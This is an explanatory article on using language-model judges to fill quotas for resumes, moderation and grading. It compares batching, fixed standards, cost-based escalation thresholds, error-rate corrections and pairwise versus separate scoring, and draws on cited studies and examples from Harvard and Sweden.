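A much cheaper system splits 1,000 resumes into 50 random batches of 20 and asks the model for the best two in each. It accepts exactly 100 resumes, as the employer wanted, but the batches aren't equally strong. About 12% of them contain no resume from the true top tenth, 27% contain one, 29% contain two and 32% contain three or more.

Every batch still gets two places, however many strong resumes it contains. Even if the model ranks each batch perfectly and the overall acceptance rate is exactly right, about 25 of the best 100 resumes lose their places to weaker ones from batches with less competition.

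Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025), in *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K*, derived the general formula while designing a fast way for AI chips to find the largest numbers in a list. Suppose the software splits a pool into *B* random batches and takes the best *k* from each. If *X* is the number of the pool's top *K* cases in a random batch, the expected share of the top *K* that gets through is

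1 − (*B* / *K*) · E[max(0, *X* − *k*)]

The expectation counts the deserving cases in a batch that exceed its number of places. Larger batches vary less in their share of strong cases, so they lose fewer:

| Resumes in each batch | Accepted from each | Lost from the best 100 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 35 |
| 20 | 2 | 25 |
| 50 | 5 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 |
| 200 | 20 | 8 |

Filling a quota batch by batch misses some of the cases that ranking the whole pool would catch. The share missed falls roughly with the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes batches about four times as large. The share is larger for smaller quotas. A moderator who flags the single worst post in every 20 to meet a 5% quota misses more than a third of the worst 5% of all posts.

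Most of the errors occur near the cutoff. A resume at the 99th percentile passes about 98% of the time. One at the 95th percentile passes 75% of the time, because it fails whenever two or more of the other 19 resumes in its batch are better. A resume at the 85th percentile should never pass, but it does about 20% of the time.

These figures apply to randomly assigned batches. If the software groups resumes in order of arrival and the strongest applicants tend to apply early, the early batches will contain many more good resumes than places, and the losses will be greater.

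### Final merges and shared anchors

The employer can recover most of the lost resumes by taking more than two from each batch and choosing among the finalists:

| Taken from each batch of 20 | Finalists | Lost from the best 100 before the final |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 150 | 9 |
| 4 | 200 | 3 |
| 5 | 250 | fewer than 1 |

The final round must rank resumes from different batches against each other, perhaps by comparing pairs, but it covers only 200 resumes instead of 1,000.

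Samaga and colleagues found a similar gain when looking for the largest 1,024 of 262,144 numbers. Taking the largest number from each of 8,192 groups found 94.2% of the top 1,024. Taking the two largest from each of 4,096 groups produced the same number of finalists but found 99.1%.

A final round has to wait for the whole pool. To answer applicants sooner, the employer can include the same anchors in every batch. If one anchor is at the 90th percentile, the software can accept every resume that the model ranks above it, so it might accept five resumes from one batch and none from another. If the model ranked perfectly, every resume in the top 10% would be accepted. Putting three anchors in each prompt of 20 leaves room for 17 new resumes, so the 1,000 resumes take 59 calls instead of 50.

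As in pairwise comparison, the model would mistakenly rank too many resumes above the anchor, so the employer would still have to calibrate the cutoff on a reference sample judged in the same kind of batches.

### Interviewers who balance each day's scores

People may apply something like a quota to small batches even when nobody asks them to. In *Daily Horizons*, Simonsohn and Gino (2013) looked for this in interviews with applicants to an American business school. They expected to find narrow bracketing, in which interviewers judge each day's applicants as a separate set and avoid giving that set scores much different from the distribution the interviewers expect overall. An interviewer who had already recommended three people in a day might then hesitate to recommend a fourth, although the four were scheduled together only by chance.

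The data covered 9,323 interviews by 31 interviewers between 2000 and 2009. Interviewers saw 4.5 applicants a day on average and gave each an overall score from 1 to 5. Simonsohn and Gino tested whether the average of the scores an interviewer had already given that day predicted the next score. They controlled for the interviewer, the date, the applicant's background and the score on the written application.

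Applicants tended to get lower scores when earlier applicants had scored higher. When the average so far was one standard deviation (0.75 points) higher, the next applicant's expected score was about 0.075 points lower. That drop is only about 8% of the standard deviation of the scores, but to make up for it, an applicant would have needed 30 more points on the GMAT, the business school admissions test, or 23 more months of work experience.

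A contrast effect could produce the same pattern if an average applicant looks worse after an excellent one. Simonsohn and Gino argued against this explanation because the day's earlier ratings had no significant effect on the interviewers' separate ratings of qualities such as communication skills. The effect on the overall score also grew as the day went on, which fits an interviewer trying to balance the day's total. Applicants' test scores and work experience showed no sign that the school had scheduled weaker applicants after stronger ones.

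The interview study's data call for some caution because journals have retracted other papers that Gino co-authored. According to Many Co-Authors, a project that Simonsohn and five of Gino's other co-authors founded, Harvard investigated for 18 months and requested four retractions over concerns about data tampering. Data Colada (2023), a blog that Simonsohn writes with two colleagues, published evidence of tampering in those four papers, which do not include the interview study. Gino denies wrongdoing and sued Harvard.

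On the project's disclosure page for the interview study, Simonsohn (2023) reports that the school's admissions office provided the data to Gino, who forwarded them to him in ten email attachments. Nine of the files showed no edits after their creation, and one showed a last edit 14 minutes after. Many applicants' names matched real students at the school. Simonsohn believed that nobody had tampered with the data and didn't plan to retract the paper, but he described his check as partial. The admissions office couldn't confirm the data because it no longer had access to the old records.

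A later study by Radbruch and Schiprowski (2021), *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, used separate data from about 29,000 interviews for a study grant, in which candidates were assigned to interviewers and time slots almost at random. In a later version that added hiring data, they found that candidates got lower assessments when the same interviewer's other candidates were better. The candidate immediately before had an especially strong influence, which looks more like contrast than like balancing a daily total. Both studies found that the other people an interviewer sees affect a candidate's result, but neither established why.

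In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires had a similar tendency to alternate their decisions. The tendency was stronger after longer streaks of the same decision. The researchers concluded that a mistaken belief that a streak is due to end explained it better than quotas did.

### Models that shift toward a middling share

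Language models show a pattern resembling narrow bracketing. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models decide which studies belonged in five literature reviews, first one at a time and then in batches of 20. The prompt set no quota. The share of studies that really belonged ranged from 2.9% to 53%.

In the four reviews where few studies belonged, batching raised the share of studies that Llama-3.3-70B included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the review where about half belonged, batching lowered that share by 25 points. GPT-5-mini also included a smaller share in that review, by 11 points, but showed no consistent pattern in the others. Llama may have been adjusting its decisions toward a moderate number of inclusions in each batch, but the evidence is thin because only one review had a high share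 of studies that belonged.

Telling the models the true share did little to correct their decisions. When Hida and colleagues added that share to Llama's batch prompts, none of the 6,642 decisions changed.

The other cases in a batch can also change individual decisions, even when the overall share stays the same. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models judge 2,000 online comments for harm and 2,000 student answers for correctness. Sorting the same items into new random batches of 25 changed 11% to 22% of the decisions, while trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. Four larger open models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions when the items were rebatched. On an easy task, star ratings of reviews, only 3% to 4% of the small models' decisions changed.

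A standard check against human labels would have missed most of this, because the small models separated good cases from bad ones about as well in batches as alone. The share of cases they flagged often changed much more. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them alone and 31% in batches, while GLM-4 flagged 48% both ways. A cutoff or prompt that an employer tuned on separate calls may therefore accept a very different share of cases once the software starts batching them.

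Part of the effect comes from the model's own earlier answers. When Xie and Alanwar replaced only the verdicts a model had already written for other items in the batch, 7% to 23% of its decisions on the next item changed. Even with only five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those the model made on single items. Judging each batch in nine different orders and taking the majority verdict still left more than half of the disagreement between batches.

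Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous cases one at a time, which no longer costs much more than judging them in batches. Providers can store the shared part of a prompt, such as a job posting, and charge a tenth of the normal price or less when later calls reuse it. If the posting and each resume are 1,000 tokens long, judging a resume in a separate call costs as much as 1,100 ordinary input tokens. Judging it in a batch of 20 without stored text costs as much as 1,050.

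## Replacing the quota with a fixed standard

Judging each case in a separate call works if the rule depends only on that case. Instead of "pass the top 10%", an employer hiring nurses could write "pass every applicant who has a current license, two years in intensive care and experience of night shifts". The agent can check each resume against that rule without seeing the others, and parallel copies of the agent don't need to coordinate.

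A quota accepts a case if F(*s*) ≥ 1 − *q*. A standard accepts it if *s* ≥ *c*, where the employer fixes the bar *c* in advance. The quota holds the share constant and lets the bar move with the pool, while the standard holds the bar constant and lets the share move. (A cutoff that an employer measured on last year's applicants and keeps for this year's also works as a standard, although it began as a quota.)

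### Swedish grades before and after the 1990s

Education researchers call a grade norm-referenced if it shows where a student stands among other students, and criterion-referenced if it shows whether the student has met stated requirements. Sweden's compulsory schools have used both kinds of grades.

From the 1960s to 1997, Swedish schools graded pupils from 1 to 5 on the assumption that knowledge was normally distributed among all pupils in the same school year nationwide. *Institutionalizing school failure* (Arensmeier, 2021) traces the idea to government inquiries in the 1930s and 1940s. These inquiries considered replacing the secondary school entrance examination with admission by primary school grades, a change that might help gifted children from poorer homes. But teachers graded inconsistently, so the inquiries proposed standardized tests to help teachers grade.

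The tests worked somewhat like a reference sample, but they were infrequent and didn't cover every subject. According to *The Negative Grading Effect in Sweden's Criterion-Referenced Grading System*, teachers also misunderstood the principle and applied it to their own classes instead of the whole country. A strong class would then get no more top grades than a weak one, which is the same error as accepting two resumes from every batch of 20.

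The criterion-referenced system that followed had three passing grades, worth 10, 15 and 20 points toward admission to upper secondary school. Unlike the old scale, it also allowed pupils to fail. Those who missed the learning objectives got no points, and nobody could enter upper secondary school without passing Swedish, mathematics and English. Arensmeier found that the reformers had expected nearly all pupils to pass, which didn't happen.

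Wikström (2005), in *Criterion-referenced measurement for educational evaluation and selection*, found that upper secondary grades nevertheless rose every year after the switch, that better performance didn't explain the rise, and that schools facing competition graded more leniently. In 2026 the Swedish parliament voted for another new system, partly to combat grade inflation. The Riksdag's announcement, *New grading system to be introduced*, describes centrally marked final national exams, whose results will count toward a student's merit rating alongside teachers' grades. Sweden is therefore trying to keep the standard fixed with an outside measurement rather than a quota.

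### What the quota is for

Harvard's written rubric reserved the A for work of "extraordinary distinction", but two thirds of all letter grades were A's. In May 2026 the faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A grades to 20% of the undergraduates in a course plus four more students, starting in fall 2027, as Harvard FAS reported in *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. The quota allows up to six A's in a course of 10 students and 24 in a course of 100.

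In *A proposal for updating grading policies*, Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading (2026) explained the failure by separating mastery, which is absolute and can be achieved by a whole class, from distinction, which is relative. The rubric didn't specify how rare distinction should be. Instructors who graded strictly also risked losing students to easier courses, so the subcommittee expected little from merely urging them to be stricter.

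A quota's purpose determines whether a fixed standard can replace it. The cap both guards against leniency and keeps a prize scarce. Other quotas reflect limited capacity, or only a guess about how many cases deserve the outcome.

When a quota is only a guess at how many cases will meet a standard, the standard can replace it without losing anything. Suppose a head of moderation asks for the worst 5% of posts because about 5% of last month's posts broke the rules. "Flag every post that breaks the rules" is what this person wanted, and it still works in a week when 1% or 12% of posts break them.

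It is harder to guard against leniency with a standard, because the same judge who is too lenient also interprets the standard. Harvard's explanation doesn't directly apply to language models, which have no enrollment to protect. But models also inflated their ratings of conference papers, and a new version can be much more or less severe than the last. An employer can drop this kind of quota if something else keeps the standard fixed, such as a set of resumes with agreed decisions that every new model version has to reproduce.

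A fixed standard can't preserve the scarcity that a quota guarantees. The subcommittee argued that if students' work really improved, that would only raise the bar for distinction and should not produce more A's. NeurIPS similarly gives about 3% of submissions a spotlight or an oral presentation, and no description of an outstanding paper can guarantee that 3% of next year's submissions will fit it.

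A fixed standard can't fully replace a quota set by limited capacity either. An employer with 100 interview slots still has to choose if 160 applicants meet the requirements. But a standard can screen cases before they are ranked. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) simulated a review process in which an AI first checks whether each paper is clearly written and free of basic errors of reasoning. People then rank the papers that pass, using short summaries first and then full reviews for the top 30% of submissions, to fill the conference's places.

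The design assumes that 800 of every 1,000 papers pass the AI's check. Since nobody can know that number beforehand, a random 5% of the rejected papers go on to the ranking stage anyway. If many of them rank well, the check is too strict. The simulation assumes how well the check performs, but an employer could audit a resume screener the same way.

In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026), a Harvard philosophy professor, describes plans for a similar combination. All truly excellent work would earn an A-minus, and the quota would apply only to the A above it.

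### Turning a quota into a cost threshold

Many capacity limits are really choices about cost. A company that tells its agent to send the most doubtful 5% of decisions to a person could often pay for more reviews but wants only those worth the money, and it can tell the agent that directly.

Let a wrong action cost *R* times as much as escalating the case to a person, and let *p* be the agent's probability of being right. If escalating costs 1, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) · *R*. Acting is worthwhile if that is no more than 1, which gives:

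act if *p* ≥ 1 − 1/*R*

If a mistake is four times as bad as a review, the agent should act when it is at least 75% sure. If a mistake is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 95%. The agent can apply this rule to a single case because it doesn't depend on the other cases.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold minimizes expected cost if the agent's probabilities are accurate. The formula also assumes that the person is always right. If the person errs with probability *e*, the expected cost of escalating rises to 1 + *eR* and the threshold drops to 1 − 1/*R* − *e*. If reviewers have time for only 50 cases a day, the company could raise the assumed cost of a review until only 50 fall below the threshold, but the cost needed, and so the threshold, would again depend on that day's pool of cases.

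DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then measured the thresholds that eight models actually use. A model predicted, for example, whether a lender had approved a loan. The prompt included a statistic showing how reliable such a prediction was, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The model then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The table shows the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, with the cost ratio that would justify such a threshold:

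| Model | Threshold | Implied *R* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model escalates more than half of its decisions even when the prediction is certain to be right. The prompt gave no costs, so none of the other thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano with the same instructions would go from treating a mistake as twice as costly as a review to treating it as 11 times as costly.

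Stating the cost in the prompt helped some models. With *R* set at 4, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 65% of the time without the stated cost and 76% with it. More reasoning raised this to 87%. For Qwen3.5-9B, stating the cost raised the figure only from 62% to 64%, but adding extended reasoning brought it to 79%.

Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation made it almost perfect, even on a kind of task absent from its training. When the researchers removed the reliability statistic from the prompt, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Its arithmetic was still right, but at *R* = 4 it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Ordinary software could do the arithmetic too, so the hard part is getting a reliable probability.

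The models often misjudged their own accuracy. Across 304 combinations of model and condition, 66% of the estimates were too high. If the threshold for acting is 75%, an agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points will act when its true probability of being right is only 65%. Averages can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

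### Predicting how many cases will pass

An employer or moderator who adopts a fixed standard will still want to know how many cases to expect the judge to select. That number depends on the judge's errors as well as on how many cases truly meet the standard.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts break a rule. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 flags 90 of them. If its specificity is 0.7, it clears 70% of the other 900 posts and flags the remaining 270. In total it flags 360 posts, or 36% of the pool, and three quarters of those flags are mistakes.

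In general, with θ as the true share of violations,

flag rate = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − θ)

This judge would flag 30% of a pool with no violations at all. If the true share of violations doubled from 10% to 20%, the flag rate would rise only from 36% to 42%. Raising the specificity to 0.95 would cut the flag rate at a true share of 10% from 36% to 13.5%. When violations are rare, the number of flags depends mostly on how often the judge flags innocent posts.

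Rogan and Gladen published a way to reverse this calculation for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.36 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.6 = 10%, which is the true rate. The correction estimates how many posts break the rule, but doesn't identify which of the 360 flags are right.

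The formula requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the judge flags violations and non-violations at the same rate, the denominator is zero, and the flags contain no information about θ. Even with a better judge, small errors in the measured rates can change the estimate a lot. In the example, the same 36% flag rate means that 17% of posts break the rule if the specificity is really 0.75, but fewer than 2% do if it is 0.65.

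People have to label cases to measure these rates. With 100 labeled posts of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the example runs from zero to a little over 20%. Narrowing it to about three points on either side would take about 2,000 labeled innocent posts. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can stay unbiased when the mix of cases changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. If this judge flagged only 25% of a large pool, the formula would give an impossible −8%, so the measured rates must no longer apply.

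The correction is useless when the judge flags nothing, because with a flag rate of zero the formula returns zero or less, however many defects there are. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders, whose automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The language model judge had often noticed problems, but the software never connected its ratings to the gate.

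Zhang and colleagues also show how a low but nonzero flag rate could understate the true rate of problems. In their example, a gate flags 10% of cases, catches about a fifth of the real problems and has a specificity between 0.95 and 1, which puts the true rate between 29% and 56%. They assumed the specificity and took the sensitivity from data counted in a different unit, so the range indicates only how large the undercount might be.

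### Whether a result should depend on rivals

The main attraction of a fixed standard is that one person's result doesn't depend on who else applied. Under a top-10% quota, an applicant who would just qualify in an ordinary year is rejected when the pool is half a standard deviation stronger, because the same resume then ranks at about the 78th percentile.

*Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), an editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, makes this objection to the university's cap on A's. It argues that courses can share a grading standard without sharing a distribution of grades. Students in Mathematics 55, an advanced course for exceptionally prepared students, have already distinguished themselves by getting in, but the cap makes them compete with each other for a limited number of A's.

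The subcommittee had tried to soften this effect. The four extra A's help small courses, which tend to attract advanced students. The subcommittee also recommended letting an easier and a harder version of a course share one cap. The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported that an earlier Harvard study of grading had warned against policies like Princeton's since-repealed 35% limit on A's because they "tend to yield unintended consequences".

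But a standard doesn't ensure equal treatment if its meaning drifts. In Harvard's philosophy courses, according to Rinard, the share of A's rose from 30% to 66% in about ten years, so an A from the end of that period doesn't mean the same to an employer as one from the start. In Sweden, a student's grade could depend on how much competition the school faced. A quota stops a lenient judge from handing out more places, but a judge who ranks badly can still give them to the wrong people.

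A fixed standard also can't remove competition when places are limited. If 160 applicants meet the standard and there are only 100 interviews, 60 will lose out to the other 100. An employer who interviews the first 100 makes the result depend on who applied early, which is harder to defend than choosing the best.

It is therefore reasonable for an outcome to depend on rivals when people compete for something scarce, but not when the outcome is supposed to be a fact about the case. A moderator shouldn't remove a harmless post because the other posts that day were even more harmless, and a nurse who can give an injection safely shouldn't fail a safety test because the rest of the class did better.

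### What to tell the person who set the quota

An agent that sees one resume per call shouldn't describe an applicant as "in the top 10%", but it can report that the applicant meets the listed requirements.

Before starting, the agent should ask the person what the number is for and whether they would rather have too many acceptances or too few. If the 10% was a guess, the agent and the person can agree on a written standard. If there are exactly 100 places, the agent should explain that it can't fill them by judging resumes one at a time, and offer to score all the applicants so that software can rank them or set a measured cutoff.

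Afterward, the person needs to know which standard the agent applied, how many cases met it and whether anyone compared the cases. A useful report might read: "I checked 1,000 resumes separately against your three requirements, and 160 met them. I did not compare applicants, so these may not be the best 160. You have 100 interview slots, so 60 of these applicants can't get one unless you add more." The count has to come from software with access to all the decisions.

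The report should also include the agent's error rates or state that nobody has measured them. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing either a judge's measured sensitivity or a corrected rate alongside its results. In the moderation example, a moderator who reads only "360 posts flagged" could mistake the count for a serious outbreak of rule-breaking. If the report adds that about 270 of those are probably false alarms, the moderator will know to check the posts before removing any.

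If nobody is available to answer the agent's questions, the agent can still score the cases and record its reasons. But it should hold back any acceptances and rejections that depend on the quota, because an employer can't easily withdraw an interview invitation.

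## Whether comparison ranks cases better than separate scoring

Software can fill a quota exactly from any ranking, whether the ranking comes from separate scores or from comparisons. The dispute is over which method ranks the right cases highest.

### Five procedures on the same papers

Huang and Zhou tested this directly. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, judge 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 from their titles and abstracts. They took 30 papers from each band of average reviewer scores from 2 to 8, plus the few papers around 1, 9 and 10. The sample therefore had far more very good and very bad papers than the real pool. The model judged them under five procedures, and the researchers compared each resulting order with the reviewers' (1 means the same order, 0 no relation):

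| Procedure | What each call showed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | One paper | 0.422 |
| Elo rating | Two papers | 0.410 |
| Group scoring | Five papers | 0.388 |
| Scoring with anchors | One paper, plus three similar ones with known scores | 0.369 |
| Swiss tournament | Two papers with similar records so far | 0.080 |

Elo is a rating system from chess. After paper A meets paper B, A's new rating is

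R(A) + 32 · (S − E), where E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

S is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and E is the expected result given the current ratings. Beating an equally rated paper adds 16 points, while beating one rated 400 points higher adds 29. Each paper took part in ten comparisons on average.

Separate scoring and Elo ordered the papers about equally well, and either could have done better on another sample. Reviewers had given about 60% of the papers an average below 6. When Huang and Zhou applied the same cutoff to the model's scores, Elo identified 66.4% of these weak papers, but separate scoring identified 4.3%. GPT-4o-mini had put 97% of its separate scores between 6 and 8. It gave a 7 to one paper that all three reviewers had given a 1.

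Much of Elo's success here comes from how the researchers rescaled the ratings. Elo ratings have no natural 1–10 scale, so the researchers gave the lowest-rated paper a 1 and the highest a 10, and scaled the rest in between. That puts the middle of the ranking near 5.5, below the cutoff of 6, however good the papers are. Even if the judge had picked the winner of every comparison at random, roughly 60% of all papers would have scored below 6, so roughly 60% of the weak ones would have been counted as caught.

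### Giving each procedure its own cutoff

Huang and Zhou then ran three of the procedures on all 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions that had scores. They left withdrawn papers out of the decisions. Reviewers had scored 59.5% of the remaining 8,655 below 6, so the researchers moved each procedure's cutoff so that it rejected as close to 59.5% as possible. This corrects where the cutoff falls without changing how the procedure ranks the papers.

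They measured the decisions with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two judges agree, *p*ₒ, with how often they would agree by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

With the matched cutoff, Elo and the reviewers each reject 59.5% of papers, so they would agree on 51.8% by chance. They actually agree on 55.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.079.

| Procedure | Calls per paper | Rank correlation | Weak papers caught, cutoff of 6 | Kappa, cutoff of 6 | Kappa, matched cutoff |
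|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring, three runs averaged | 3 | 0.204 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Elo rating | 12.5 | 0.142 | 61.4% | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| Swiss tournament | 7 | 0.113 | 80.6% | 0.061 | 0.078 |

Separate scoring went from last place to first. Its lead over Elo is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it used 24% as many calls.

Huang and Zhou treat the matched cutoff as a diagnostic, not a method, because a conference doesn't know in advance how many of its papers deserve rejection. An employer with a quota already knows the share, so the matched results are the relevant ones for quotas.

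Both methods still performed poorly. Rejecting every paper would have agreed with the reviewers 59.5% of the time, compared with 57.7% for separate scoring with its matched cutoff. A conference with places to fill can't reject every paper, but both methods were also only modestly better than a random draw. If the conference had drawn papers at random, 40.5% of the places would have gone to papers that reviewers scored 6 or higher. The published figures imply about 48% for separate scoring and 45% for Elo. A single human reviewer, measured against the average of the others, reached a kappa of 0.341.

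The correlations are lower than in the first test because the full pool is harder to rank. About 61% of all submissions had average scores from 5 to just under 7, so most papers scored close to many others.

### The same number of calls

In the 232-paper test, Elo used five calls per paper, since each paper was in ten comparisons and each comparison covered two papers. Huang and Zhou also scored each paper separately five times and averaged the scores. Averaging raised the rank correlation from 0.396 for a single run to 0.482, compared with 0.410 for Elo. With matched cutoffs, kappa was 0.296 for separate scoring and 0.225 for Elo. Kappa varied between 0.251 and 0.349 as the number of runs grew, so the exact size of the lead means little. Averaging hardly changed the decisions at the fixed cutoff of 6, because every run inflated the scores in the same way.

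More comparisons probably wouldn't have improved Elo's ranking much. On the full set, going from 15 to 25 comparisons per paper raised its rank correlation only from 0.132 to 0.142. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.811, so a paper's position depended partly on which papers it was compared with. A Bradley–Terry model might have helped, because it fits all the results at once and doesn't depend on their order, whereas Huang and Zhou updated the ratings one comparison at a time.

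Separate scoring gave 87 of the 232 papers the same top score, but a 10% quota has room for only 23. A single run couldn't show which of the 87 were best, though as a group they were better than average. If 20 of them were drawn at random, on average 61% would have a reviewer score of 6 or higher, compared with 55% of Elo's top 20.

Huang and Zhou first had the model score papers in groups of five drawn from a list sorted by reviewer score, so each group held papers of nearly equal quality. In one group, the human averages ran from 1.0 to 1.4, but the model gave these bad papers 8, 6, 5, 7 and 8, even though it saw all five together. Random groups raised the rank correlation from 0.155 to about 0.3 for a single run. Averaging three runs raised it to 0.388, compared with 0.460 for three averaged runs of separate scoring.

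Group scores predicted citations better. Among 126 papers with citation data, their rank correlation with later citations was 0.380, compared with 0.308 for Elo and 0.238 for separate scores. The group scores' correlation was still 0.304 after the researchers controlled for the reviewers' scores, which had a correlation of 0.568. Because the sample is small, Huang and Zhou call this a direction worth testing, but it suggests that the best procedure depends partly on what the ranking is supposed to predict.

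The study's main weakness is its reliance on one old model reading abstracts. Two other models, Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, ordered the 232 papers poorly under nearly every procedure. Llama did best with the Swiss tournament (0.140) and GPT-OSS with groups of five (0.338). The study is good evidence that comparison isn't automatically better, but an employer can't use it to determine which method would work best with a model from late 2026.

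### Where comparison has won

The strongest result for comparison comes from a different task, choosing the best of several answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The study measured how much its choices gained over random ones:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

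Each term is the average quality of the chosen answers. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but its recovery was only 21.0%. One reason is that some prompts get better answers than others. Detecting this raised GPT-5's overall correlation but didn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27. An employer who tests a screener on resumes for many different jobs at once could be misled in the same way.

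The other reason was ties, which affected 67% of pairs. The study then took 7,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-5 compare the two directly:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when one answer came out ahead | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

When GPT-5 had separately given two answers the same score but the reference preferred one, it nearly always chose one when comparing them and was right 78.5% of the time. It could evidently detect differences that its separate scores didn't reflect.

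Probability-weighted scores might achieve much of this gain without comparing cases. If a tie counts as half right, separate scoring was right on 60.5% of the pairs and comparison on 80.6%. In the test of GPT-4o described earlier, probability-weighted scores favored the better response in about 72% of tied pairs. If they worked as well on the tied pairs here, separate scoring would be right on about 73% of all pairs, closing nearly two thirds of the gap.

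The difference is larger in essay scoring. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Shibata and Miyamura in which Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with human marks was 0.633 when it compared essays in pairs and 0.021 when it scored them separately. The measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It also penalizes marks at the wrong level when the essays are in the right order, so marks at the wrong level could explain part of the difference, as they did for the conference papers.

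Uehara's own test shows that coarse scores can still rank cases well. A DeepSeek model scored the fluency of 130 recorded English learners one at a time. It used only about six different scores, so 27% of pairs tied, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.774 with the average of about 80 human raters. Combining the scores with a measure based mainly on pauses and speaking speed broke the ties and raised the correlation to 0.818.

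### Coarse scores

Both results appear in a single study of political texts. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had models rate survey answers for fear of immigration, campaign ads for negativity, and statements in Congress for grandstanding. Comparing texts in pairs worked better than asking for a plain score from 1 to 9. Once the software used probability-weighted scores, separate scoring matched or beat comparison. These are the rank correlations with human judgments when the prompt included five examples:

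| Texts | Qwen-2.5-72B, pairs | Qwen-2.5-72B, separate | Llama-3.1-8B, pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Campaign ads | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Statements in Congress | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

The human reference came from pairwise comparisons, so the test should, if anything, have favored the pairwise method. Comparison also required many more judgments, since each text appeared in 20 to 38 pairs on average and the models judged every pair in both orders.

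Weighting helps less when a model puts almost all of its probability on one score. Llama-3.3-70B did this for most of the campaign ads, giving them a 1 or an 8, so its weighted scores stayed bunched near those two numbers. It still ranked the ads well, but the distances between its scores meant little. The ranking is enough to apply a quota unless the cutoff falls inside one of the bunches.

Licht and colleagues also trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model, on 2,000 pairs that people had judged. The trained model scores each text alone, so new cases don't need to be compared. Its rank correlations were 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73 on the three sets, against 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 for the best prompted models. An employer with a few thousand past comparisons could train a model this way and still use a simple measured cutoff.

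The opposite extreme is to ask for only a yes or a no. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, created 210 resumes for fourteen jobs by adding or removing qualifications from a basic resume for each job. Experts agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgments. Four open models then judged every resume twenty times. The table shows how often removing one required qualification lowered the average judgment, as a share of the fourteen jobs:

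| Model | Yes or no | Score from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 93% | 79% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 43% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% |

For the backend software engineer job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed from a resume, but it shortlisted both versions every time. A company that compared pairwise judging with these yes-or-no answers would find a large advantage for pairs, but that would not show a problem with separate scoring, because the average scores also distinguished the two versions.

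### Close rivals, models and budgets

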